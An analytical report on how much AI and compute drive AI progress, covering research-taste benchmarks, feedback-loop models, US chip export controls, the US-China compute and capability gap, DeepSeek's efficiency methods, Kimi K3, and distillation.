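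METR attributed 80 percent of Anthropic's acceleration to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more chips. In his model, software progress is proportional to labour<sup>0.55</sup> × compute<sup>0.45</sup>. For progress to double without extra compute, AI would have to make research labour 3.5 times as large. If compute also doubles, labour needs only to double, and compute accounts for 45 percent of the gain on a logarithmic scale. When Tadepalli allows for the growth in compute, AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration falls below half.

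This objection depends partly on how one assigns credit. If Anthropic bought the extra chips only because AI had made its researchers more productive, then AI indirectly caused that part of the gain too. But a company that couldn't get the chips would still have sped up less.

### Choosing better experiments

AI could also make each researcher better at choosing experiments, an ability known as taste. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured part of this ability with eight open-ended AI research tasks, such as selecting pretraining data or fine-tuning a model. The person or model being tested designed each experiment and interpreted the result, while the same coding agent did all the programming. Each attempt could last up to 120 hours and use one H100 chip for up to 40 of them.

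Twenty-four experts attempted the tasks, at least two for each, and the best human attempt on each task served as the baseline. The experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experiment compute as this baseline, with a 95 percent interval from 1.15 to 4.37. If the experts' score took 40 hours of computing, for example, Opus 5.5 would reach it in a little over 17. An attempt cost $282 on average for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for an expert.

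Good taste has the same effect as extra chips, so it helps most when extra researchers help least. In the first table, when $\sigma$ is 0.5, ten times as many researchers raised research effort only 1.8-fold. If better taste also let them use compute 2.3 times as efficiently, the gain would be 3.7-fold. When $\sigma$ is 2.58, the same improvement in taste would raise the gain from 4.6-fold to 5.6-fold.

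The efficiency of the best models on these tasks has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Recent progress has therefore been mostly in how quickly models reach a good result.

Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for original ideas. None of the 540 model submissions they checked contained a structural component new to the literature. Neither did the experts' submissions, so the finding may reflect the limits of what anyone can invent in 40 hours on one chip more than a difference between people and models.

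People were better at judging whether a result was real. The strongest experts first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result.

The tasks were also easier to measure than most frontier research. Scoring usually took less than ten minutes, and the test-takers didn't have to decide which problem was worth working on. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method in four of the tasks, an earlier model, Opus 5.0, went from 1.12 to 0.54 times as efficient as experts who could see scores, though with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. The overall result is strong evidence that models can match experts at small, well-defined experiments, but weaker evidence about research that uses thousands of chips.

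One of their trials tested whether thinking can replace experiments. They made Opus 5.0 keep thinking while its experiments ran, and it became 1.38 times as efficient with experiment compute, although the margin of error includes no gain. The total cost rose by 53 percent. The extra thinking is poor value when 40 hours on the chip cost only $100, but it would be cheap compared with an experiment on thousands of chips.

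A model that can predict the result of an experiment may not need to run it. Jaffe and Sherburn gave models descriptions of 1,173 past experiments and asked them to predict the scores. The best models have closed about half the gap between naively guessing that the score will be the same as last time and the limit set by random variation. If the trend continues, models will close 90 percent of the gap by about October 2030.

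### Whether the gains feed on themselves

If AI systems did all the research, better algorithms would let a developer run more AI researchers on the same chips, and they would then find still better algorithms. Ho and Whitfill use a number, $r$, to describe whether this loop speeds up. Doubling the research input multiplies software efficiency by $2^r$. If $r$ is above 1, each round of improvement makes the next one faster, and if it is below 1, progress gradually slows.

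Their central estimates are above 1, but the uncertainty ranges include values below 1. They also assume that researchers are the only input to research. If $\sigma$ is 1 and compute has a weight of two thirds, a fixed stock of chips for experiments cuts every estimate to a third, which puts them all below 1. If $\sigma$ is below 1, Whitfill and Wu find that the loop keeps accelerating only if ideas become easier to find as algorithms improve. They consider that implausible, because human researchers alone could then have caused an explosion.

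Better algorithms might also ease the shortage, because a method that halves the compute needed for a given capability lets researchers run twice as many experiments at that level. Whitfill and Wu reply that the method makes the frontier model more efficient in the same proportion, so the number of experiments at the frontier doesn't rise. The answer depends on whether researchers can keep learning from experiments at a fixed capability or need experiments that keep up with the latest models.

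Even with plenty of chips, a developer may not be able to use a million AI researchers at once. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) argues that standard models of research leave out this limit. The models account for duplicated work through $\lambda$, but they put no ceiling on the speed of progress. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, a millionfold increase in research effort still makes progress a thousand times as fast in these models, and a large enough increase would produce any amount of progress by tomorrow.

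Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, adds that there is a limit to how much research people or AI systems can usefully do in parallel, partly because some experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. If a project needs ten experiments in a row and each takes three days, it will take 30 days however many researchers work on it. More chips would let a developer run more projects at once, but finishing this one sooner would require faster chips, shorter experiments, or better research taste, which could reduce the number of experiments needed.

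The other part comes from coordination, because researchers have to divide the work, avoid repeating one another and combine their results. This may be easier for AI systems than for people. Copies of a model start with the same knowledge and can share code and experiment logs immediately, so Trammell expects a large one-time gain when they take over the research. But copies also have the same biases. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

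The effect on the feedback loop depends on how fast the tools for dividing and recombining work improve. If they keep up with the growing number of AI researchers, the usual prediction of an explosion still holds. If they improve more slowly than that but faster than the technology as a whole, the explosion happens later. If they only just sustain steady growth, automating research may raise the growth rate once but not keep raising it.

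Nobody has a good estimate of which case applies. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger teams of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, to find the size at which extra agents mostly duplicate work.

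## Why export controls target chips and not data, algorithms or people

A shortage of chips slows a developer even if it has good researchers, so a government that wants to hold back a rival has a reason to restrict chips. It has a similar reason to restrict data or talent, but it can only withhold what it can stop at a border. The United States has limited exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. It has not restricted most training text, published research or AI researchers, and its restrictions on data and people have mostly had other aims.

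### What makes an input easy to withhold

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, compared the inputs on four properties. An input is detectable if outsiders can tell who is using a lot of it, excludable if its holder can stop others from using it, and quantifiable if officials can measure how much of it someone has. The fourth property is how few suppliers it has. The team also rated trained models, the output of the process:

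| | Detectable | Excludable | Quantifiable | Concentrated supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Talent | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Trained models | Low | Medium | Low | High |

(These ratings are judgements. The team accepts that its focus on deep learning, which needs unusually large amounts of compute, tilts the analysis towards compute.)

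Export controls target chips rather than data or algorithms largely because data and algorithms can be copied. While one developer is using a chip, nobody else can use the same computing power. A data set or a program can be in a thousand places at once, and deleting the original doesn't remove the copies. If a hacker breaks into a data centre, the owner can lock the hacker out and get all the computing power back, but can't take back a stolen file.

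Chips are also easy to count and compare. US export rules use a measure called total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it handles. Nvidia's H100 does about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 16,000. There is no equivalent measure for researchers. Citation counts are one substitute, but Sastry and colleagues point out that these vary by field and favour older researchers.

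Large data centres are hard to hide because they can cover several football fields and draw more than 100 megawatts. Only about 140 of that size existed in 2023. But an owner could build one underground or inside another industrial site, and a satellite photograph can't show whether the computers are training a language model or storing photos.

How soon a rival can replace an input also matters, because a monopoly that lasts less than a year gives a government little leverage. Rivals released their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, but the machines that print the most advanced chips took decades and billions of dollars to develop.

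### How companies make an AI chip

Nvidia designs most AI chips but owns no chip factories. According to figures that Sastry and colleagues collected, it had more than 90 percent of the market for data-centre graphics processors, the main chips for training AI. It sends its designs to a foundry, a factory that makes chips for other companies. The leading foundry is TSMC in Taiwan. In 2020, TSMC had about 90 percent of the contract market for chips of the 10-nanometre generation and newer, and Samsung had the rest.

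A foundry builds each chip in layers, using light to print each layer's pattern on a disc of silicon. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that print with it. Older machines can print patterns almost as fine by printing a layer in several passes, but this takes longer and spoils more chips.

The processor also needs memory that can keep up with it, or it will spend much of its time waiting for the model's weights. High-bandwidth memory consists of memory chips stacked and placed next to the processor in the same package, and three companies make almost all of it.

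| Stage | Main suppliers | Where they are based |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia | United States |
| EUV machines | ASML | Netherlands |
| Manufacture | TSMC | Taiwan |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |

Many of these suppliers are outside the United States, so concentration alone doesn't give the US government control over their exports. That control comes largely from the foreign direct product rule, which applies American export law to certain goods that foreign companies make with American technology or software. TSMC uses American tools in its factories, so it may need an American licence to make an advanced chip in Taiwan for a Chinese customer.

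The United States used this power more cautiously for chipmaking machines. Former White House official Ben Buchanan told ChinaTalk that the more aggressive option would have been to ban their sale to China through the foreign direct product rule. The administration negotiated with the Dutch and Japanese governments instead. The interviewer, Jordan Schneider, pointed to a chart in which exports of chipmaking equipment doubled after the controls began. A country that can't buy enough chips but can still buy many of the machines has a reason to make its own chips and some of the equipment it needs.

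### Restricting data

Anyone can download the Common Crawl web archive, and an export ban would not remove the copies people already have. A government could make future web pages harder to collect, but only by also hiding them from its own developers and citizens.

The United States does restrict some data. Since April 2025, a Justice Department rule has prohibited or limited deals that would give China and five other countries access to bulk personal data about Americans. The rule covers, for example, genetic data on more than 100 people, the precise locations of more than 1,000 devices, and health or financial records on more than 10,000 people.

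The rule is mainly meant to stop foreign intelligence services from tracking, profiling or blackmailing people. The executive order behind it does mention that the restricted data could help rivals build AI systems. But the rule excludes publicly available information, which includes most of the text that language models learn from. The restricted records are more like the mobile payment and bicycle hire data that Kai-Fu Lee thought would give China its advantage.

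Data that experts write to order would be easier to withhold, because its best-known suppliers are American and the United States could require a licence for their sales to Chinese developers. Sastry and colleagues' low rating for concentration therefore fits web text better than it fits this newer kind of data. But a Chinese developer could hire its own lawyers and programmers to write such data, and a single leaked copy could supply everyone else.

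### Restricting ideas and people

American export rules generally exempt published information, including the many papers on how to build and train AI models. Restricting an idea after publication would probably fail anyway. In the 1970s the US government tried and failed to restrict access to RSA, an encryption method.

An algorithm is easier to protect if its owner keeps it secret. In 2020 China began requiring licences to export the kind of algorithm that TikTok uses to recommend videos. That was practical because TikTok's owner, ByteDance, had never published the code. Leading AI companies have also become more secretive, but their employees still know the methods and can take them to another employer.

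The United States came closest to controlling AI software in January 2025, with a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models. The government never enforced the rule. In November 2026 it removed the category for model weights, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

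The October 2022 controls did restrict people. American citizens, permanent residents and companies need a licence to help develop or make advanced chips at factories in China. ASML responded by telling its American staff to stop serving customers there. This rule supports the chip controls, because a Chinese factory needs people who can install and repair its machines. It doesn't cover ordinary work on AI models.

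A wider restriction on researchers could easily backfire. If most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there, as Anson Ho reports, refusing them visas would leave more of them available to Chinese companies. Countries that attract researchers gain more by letting them in than by trying to keep a rival from hiring them. Sastry and colleagues add that privacy and the freedoms of association and thought rightly limit how much a government can control talent.

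### From the first chip controls to the H200

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the export rules. In October 2022 it began to require licences for sales to China of chips that exceeded two thresholds, one for processing performance and one for the speed of connections to other chips. Nvidia soon offered the A800, a version of its A100 with slower connections. The A800 fell below the second threshold, so Nvidia could sell it in China without a licence.

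A year later BIS replaced the connection test with one for performance density (a chip's performance divided by its area). This made it harder to get round the rule by using many smaller chips. The 2023 rule also required a licence for sales anywhere in the world to companies headquartered in China or other restricted countries, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* explains. Otherwise a Chinese company could have bought the chips through a foreign subsidiary.

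Buchanan told ChinaTalk that he would have liked to use the density test from the start and to restrict high-bandwidth memory earlier. BIS did not restrict that memory until December 2024.

The Biden administration's last major step was the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which also covered model weights. It would have created a worldwide licensing system, with easier access for countries and companies that accepted security conditions. Most of the rule was due to take effect on 15 May, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. That month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

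In April 2025 the administration blocked sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to meet the 2023 limits. That summer it agreed to let sales resume in return for 15 percent of the revenue.

President Trump then allowed sales of the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers after a summit with Xi Jinping, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The H200 calculates about as fast as the H100 but has more memory. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the change into law. Officials would now consider each licence application for the H200 and similar or weaker chips individually, instead of presuming that they would refuse it.

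The US Bureau of Industry and Security approved the sale of more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to China, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that companies applied to sell, according to licence records in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). CNA's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the bureau gave the approvals over six months, and that some were for companies on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military-backed firms.

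Far fewer chips seem to have arrived. In July 2026, Commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). One reason is that Beijing also required import licences. It approved the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent in August, but each company had to keep most of its American-licensed allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, outside the mainland (James 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

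Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips to China in the quarter ending 25 October. At an assumed price of $20,000 to $30,000 each, that is 80,000 to 120,000 chips, roughly a tenth of the number that BIS approved. In November the company said, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them and had no current plans to resume.

### Renting chips in another country

A developer doesn't need to own a chip to use it. Chinese companies, for instance, could rent computing power in Malaysia on chips they couldn't import. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that one supplier was Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that investigators also suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed joined a US trade blacklist on 23 November 2026.

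On 16 November 2026, the government announced a rule on renting computing power, which took effect on the 19th. The rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), requires exporters to get a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre that provides a significant amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or other listed countries. The requirement also applies if a data centre takes on such customers after the chips arrive. Data centres that were already serving them have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, or they may face restrictions on future exports.

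"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, or about 750 H100s at 16,000 TPP each. At 35 percent of their peak speed, these chips would take about six months to perform the 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations that Epoch AI estimates for DeepSeek-R1, and about 12 years to reach 10<sup>26</sup>, roughly the scale of the largest runs of 2025. The threshold therefore allows useful research but not a frontier training run.

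Linked data centres count as one, so a provider can't stay under the limit by splitting a customer's work between connected sites. A Chinese company might still rent smaller amounts of compute from several unconnected providers, but it would struggle to combine them for one large training run.

The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products or videos for users. The exemption will be hard to police because the same chips can run recommender systems and train language models. Counting a customer's chips won't show what they are used for, so someone has to check what the customer is running.

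The main controls in force in early December 2026 are:

| Transaction | Treatment |
|---|---|
| H200s and similar or weaker restricted chips to China | Licence, with case-by-case review |
| More powerful AI chips to China | Licence, with a presumption of denial |
| Restricted chips to a Chinese-headquartered company in another country | Licence |
| Chips for a foreign data centre that rents more than 12 million TPP to such companies | Licence, with case-by-case review |
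| Restricted chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Licence, except for US-headquartered companies if the exporter reports the sale |

The November rule also makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign foundries. A foundry must presume that an advanced chip is a restricted AI chip unless it can show otherwise, and the rule removes some of the ways to do that.

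The new rule is open for public comment until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster thinks some of the rule's claims about the legality of earlier rental arrangements can be contested. Congress may go further. Tang reports that the House has passed a bill on remote access and that senators have proposed letting Congress review licences for advanced chips.

### Whether a controllable input is also a decisive one

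The properties that make chips controllable don't show that chips contribute most to AI progress. Even if algorithms contributed twice as much as compute, the United States would still find compute easier to restrict. Restricting an input slows a country's AI progress only if that input is also scarce there. A Chinese developer with idle chips could lose some of them without slowing down, like the developer with surplus text in the toy example.

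Buchanan had separate reasons to think compute was important. He told ChinaTalk that the scaling laws convinced him between 2018 and 2020, and that GPT-3 added more evidence. He and his colleagues spent 2021 and 2022 putting the controls in place. They also justified the controls by citing other uses of advanced chips, such as nuclear weapons work and code-breaking, so the case didn't rest entirely on a forecast about AI.

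There are signs that compute is scarce in China. In November 2026, users there reported that DeepSeek had introduced daily caps and was cutting off long conversations for people who didn't pay (Lim, 2026, *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified*). The applications for 3.4 million chips also suggest scarcity, though applying for a licence costs much less than buying a chip. DeepSeek's limits show a shortage of compute for serving customers, which may affect training too, since a company can often use the same chips for both. This evidence doesn't show how much such shortages have slowed Chinese developers.

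Even scarce chips are hard to withhold if enforcement is weak, so they may deserve their high rating for excludability only while someone checks who has them. Buchanan thought the best argument against the controls was that the government couldn't enforce them, though he never heard it at the time. BIS was chronically short of money, and Chinese companies could buy through subsidiaries. He rejected the conclusion but said he would have strengthened enforcement. In its statement, the House committee accuses Nvidia of asking to use possible smuggling fronts to help with sales to Chinese companies, which suggests that the problem remains.

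Buchanan also makes a more modest claim for export controls than the word "decisive" suggests. He said a lead in compute gives the United States time, but "if we don't use that time, we get zero points." He worries that other countries could make better military use of AI even if American companies build the best models.

### Whether controls speed up Chinese self-reliance

The main objection to the controls is that they encourage China to build a chip industry that will make them useless. If Chinese developers can't buy from Nvidia, they have to buy from Chinese chipmakers, who can spend the extra revenue on better products. Developers also adapt their software to the new chips, which makes them less likely to go back. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, was the best-known advocate of this view, though Nvidia also stood to gain from selling more chips.

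China was trying to become self-reliant in chips well before 2022. It set up a national fund for the industry in 2014 and included domestic chips in its "Made in China 2025" plan a year later. When Washington offered the H200, Beijing limited imports. That is good evidence that selling China more chips wouldn't end its push for self-reliance. It is weaker evidence that the controls had no effect on that push, because Beijing may have limited imports partly to avoid being cut off again.

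*Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 analysis by the research firm Rhodium Group, estimates how many times more compute the United States would have than Chinese companies under two policies. The first would let Chinese companies rent American chips through large US cloud providers. The second would enforce strict limits on renting and smuggling and withdraw the H200 licences.

| US policy | Lead in 2027 | Lead in 2030 if Chinese chip production grows slowly | Lead in 2030 if it grows quickly |
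|---|---|---|---|
| Rental through US companies | 7-fold | 5-fold | 3-fold |
| Strict enforcement | 12-fold | 17-fold | 5-fold |

If Chinese production grows equally fast under both policies, strict enforcement leaves the United States with a larger lead in every case. But Huang argues that strict controls make Chinese production grow faster. If strict controls turned slow growth into fast growth, the United States would have a fivefold lead in 2030 under either policy. Strict enforcement would then have increased the lead in 2027 but not in 2030.

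I think the objection probably overstates how much American policy affects the pace of Chinese production. Money and determination can't quickly replace machines that took decades to develop, and Chinese chipmakers already had strong government support. The objection has more force if the United States restricts chips but lets China keep buying the equipment to make them.

The value of a temporary lead depends on how quickly AI's effects arrive. According to Rhodium Group, Anthropic and others who favour strict controls argue that AI may soon speed up its own development so much that a lead over the next few years will be decisive. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it also has an interest in the controls. If AI's effects arrive more gradually, the size of the lead in 2030 or later matters more, and so does any help that the controls give to Chinese chipmakers.

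China can also retaliate by restricting exports of materials whose supply it dominates. In September 2025 the United States extended its trade blacklist to companies owned by firms already on it. In October China announced worldwide export controls on rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics. Each side then agreed to suspend its measures, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025). China also agreed to license exports of two chipmaking materials, gallium and germanium, to American customers and their suppliers.

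## What happened when Chinese developers were short of compute

The chip controls also work as a rough test of which input is scarce. If compute is what limits progress at the frontier, Chinese developers should fall behind when they can't get enough chips, but they should keep up if good researchers, better algorithms or well-chosen data can take the place of chips. The controls weren't designed as a test, and for most of their four years the shortage was milder than intended, because Chinese companies could rent American chips abroad and buy smuggled ones at home.

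### The gap in compute

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of estimates updated in November 2026, reports that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips that China makes itself. The gap looks larger when measured by ownership. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world total at the end of 2025, and that their share was falling.

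The ownership figure leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's compute, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Neither share includes the chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

The gap between individual companies can be wider. Anson Ho reported in Epoch AI's newsletter in April 2026 that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu (also called Z.ai) combined. OpenAI's lead over them was even larger. Export controls are only part of the reason. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, so the smaller ones probably couldn't have paid for ten times the chips even without the controls.

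### The gap in capability

Epoch AI also compares American and Chinese models on its combined index of benchmarks. From 2023 to the end of 2025, every model that led the index was American. Chinese models reached the same scores an average of seven months later, with lags ranging from four to 14 months. For example, Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Beijing start-up Moonshot released in November 2025, scored 145.1. OpenAI's o3 had scored 146.8 almost seven months earlier.

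The gap seems to have narrowed in 2026. NDTV's *Chinese AI innovations like Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8 Max* reports estimates from the UK's AI Security Institute comparing Chinese open-weight models with the best closed ones. Epoch AI made a similar comparison for all open-weight models, many of which are Chinese.

| Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|
| Chinese and American models, 2023 to 2025 (Epoch AI) | 7 months on average |
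| Chinese open-weight and closed frontier models, most of 2025 (AI Security Institute) | 6 to 10 months |
| The same comparison in 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| All open-weight and closed frontier models, early 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months on average |

A lag of seven months sounds small beside a tenfold gap in compute, but the two figures fit together quite well. Suppose that developers in both countries have equally good software and that effective compute at the frontier grows by a factor of $g$ each year. A developer with $1/k$ of the leader's compute then reaches a given level of capability after a delay of

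$$\text{lag in years} = \frac{\ln k}{\ln g}$$

If training compute grows fivefold a year and software improves sixfold, $g$ is 30. Here are the delays for that case and for two other published rates of software progress:

| Yearly software progress | Sixfold compute gap | Tenfold gap | Twelvefold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 7.9 months | 10.2 months | 11.0 months |
| 6-fold | 6.3 months | 8.1 months | 8.8 months |
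| 16-fold | 4.9 months | 6.3 months | 6.8 months |

This is only a rough guide, because a gap in total compute may not carry over to each training run. But the frontier moves so fast that even a developer with a tenth of the chips is less than a year behind, so the short lag is not evidence against the importance of compute.

### What DeepSeek did with fewer chips

DeepSeek is the best-known example used to argue that skill matters more than chips. Its reasoning model R1, released in January 2025, came close to OpenAI's o1 on some benchmarks. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train, compared with 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> for o1, though the o1 estimate is very speculative.

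Some of the saving came from the model's mixture-of-experts design. DeepSeek's researchers also invented methods of their own, and Ho singles out two.

When a language model generates a token, it uses stored numbers about every earlier token, and in a long text these take up a lot of a chip's memory. Multi-head latent attention (MLA) compresses these numbers, so the same chip can handle longer texts or more users.

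Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) makes reinforcement learning cheaper. A common older method trains a second model, often as large as the first, to predict how well an attempt should score. GRPO instead has the model make a group of attempts at the same problem and compares each score $r_i$ with the group's mean $\bar{r}$ and standard deviation $s$:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

If one of four attempts succeeds and scores 1, while the others score 0, the successful attempt gets an $A$ of 1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. Training then makes the successful attempt more likely and the failures less likely, without a second model.

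According to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*, from early 2025, many people concluded that if clever engineering could save so much, the chip controls rested on the false assumption that a developer needs huge numbers of the best chips to compete.

DeepSeek's R1 scored 139.3 on Epoch AI's index. xAI's Grok 3, which came out a month later, scored 138.7 with almost 90 times as much training compute. Ho thinks Grok 3 was probably inefficient for its size, so the comparison may reflect xAI's inefficiency as much as DeepSeek's skill, but it does show that a company can waste a very large advantage in chips.

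DeepSeek also released R1's weights, and several Chinese developers followed its example. Baidu, which had been committed to closed models, cited DeepSeek when it released its ERNIE 4.5 model openly. Open publication spares other developers some research, but American developers benefit too.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Until then, American policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). K3's results varied a lot from test to test:

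| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|
| Building web pages, rated by people's preferences | 1,679 | 1,631 (Claude Fable 5) |
| Realistic office tasks, Elo rating | 1,543 | 1,574 (Claude Fable 5) |
| Hardest level of FrontierMath | About 39% | Close to 90% |

The web-page and mathematics results come from The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*, and the office tasks from Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026). On the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published itself, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 and Fable 5 on 12, by the count of scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

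Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute made the strongest claim, in a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI". He wrote that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 had overturned the conventional wisdom that China was six to eight months behind, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. A month later, *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) rated China level with the G7 countries and their partners in AI models, but well behind them in chips and cloud computing.

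The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz disagreed about K3. In *On Kimi K3*, he put it at least four months behind the best closed models, and probably six, and expected it to do worse in practice than on benchmarks. He added that models now improve more in a month than they used to. *On Kimi K3* also points out that a preliminary, unofficial score on Epoch AI's index put K3 exactly on the existing trend line for Chinese models.

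K3 is a poor example of success without compute. Moonshot's researchers clearly used their chips well, but they had a lot of good ones. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek-V4, and Mowshowitz thought it performed in practice about as well as one would expect of a Kimi model that size. On the office tasks, it took nearly an hour per task on average and cost more to run than Opus 4.8. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später*, cites a report by The Information that Nvidia chips abroad were crucial to K3's development.

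### Inventing and copying

In the April analysis, Ho judged that a tenfold gap in compute was probably too large to close. Ho considered three ways a developer with less compute might catch up: inventing better methods, copying other developers' methods, and distilling stronger models. Each helps it catch up only if it gains more than its rivals with more compute do. If DeepSeek halves the compute needed to train a model and OpenAI adopts the same method, both get twice as much from their chips and the gap is still tenfold.

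Having less compute may give a company one advantage in inventing new methods. It has more reason to try risky ideas that could save compute, and it loses less when one fails because its training runs are smaller. A company planning an enormous run may prefer a method it already trusts. But companies with more compute can test more ideas at a realistic scale, attract more of the best researchers, and gain more from methods whose benefit grows with compute. Ho therefore thinks they are more likely to invent the next important method.

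Copying helps developers catch up, but it takes time even when the method is known. Suppose a developer understands a rival's new model on the day it comes out but needs three months to train its own. If effective compute at the frontier grows 30-fold a year, the leader will have improved by the equivalent of a 2.3-fold increase in compute in those three months. Leaders can also copy followers, and open weights make a model especially easy to study.

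### Distillation: data made with another company's compute

Ho considers distillation the most promising of the three routes. Strictly, it means training a student model to match the probabilities that a teacher model assigns to every possible next token. The companies in this dispute mostly sell access to text, so a rival collects written answers and trains on those, which people also call distillation.

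The answers are data, but they are valuable because someone else has already paid for the compute that made them good. Ho reports that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1. The model uses 37 billion parameters for each token, so writing that much text takes about 3 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP, and training a 32-billion-parameter student on it once takes about 8 × 10<sup>20</sup>. Training R1 took about 5,000 times as much as training the student on its answers. (The student still needs its own pretraining, which this calculation leaves out.)

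DeepSeek distilled R1 into several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. The results show how much survives in students of different sizes:

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
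| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

AIME and MATH are both sets of competition mathematics problems. The smallest student keeps most of the teacher's MATH score but only just over a third of its AIME score. On GPQA Diamond, whose questions have four possible answers, the student does only a little better than guessing.

The measured savings depend just as much on the test. Ho estimates that distillation cut the pretraining compute needed to reach a given score several-fold on GPQA Diamond and more than a hundredfold on MATH. A developer who wants a broadly capable model saves less. Olmo 3, an open model whose training included distillation, beat the best open models of its size across several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens. Ho treats this saving as an upper limit for distillation because other improvements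 contributed too.

OpenAI's mini models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they learned from, yet people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56 percent of the time. But the mini models often do clearly worse on tests that require a lot of factual knowledge.

Distillation also doesn't remove the need for reinforcement learning. To reason well in many kinds of environment, a model usually has to learn from its own attempts as well as a teacher model's answers, so the developer still needs practice tasks and the chips to run them.

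If distillation narrows a tenfold gap in compute to a threefold one, the lag formula gives about four months instead of eight. That narrowing would fit Ho's overall guess, and a four-month lag is close to the estimates for 2026. The match with those estimates may be a coincidence, since no one has measured how much distillation contributed to the Chinese models they cover.

American companies say that distillation contributed a lot. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models, and in September 2026 it linked more than 23 million exchanges with Claude to Moonshot, according to *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026). Ho estimates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude, 25 times as many as it takes to distil R1. The accusers compete with the companies they accuse, and only the accusers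 can see the full records.

The difference between distilled answers and web text matters for policy because the company that runs a closed model decides whom to serve and what to show them, while nobody can withdraw Common Crawl. A developer that relies on another company's model for training data therefore depends on a supplier that can cut it off, much as it depends on Nvidia for chips.
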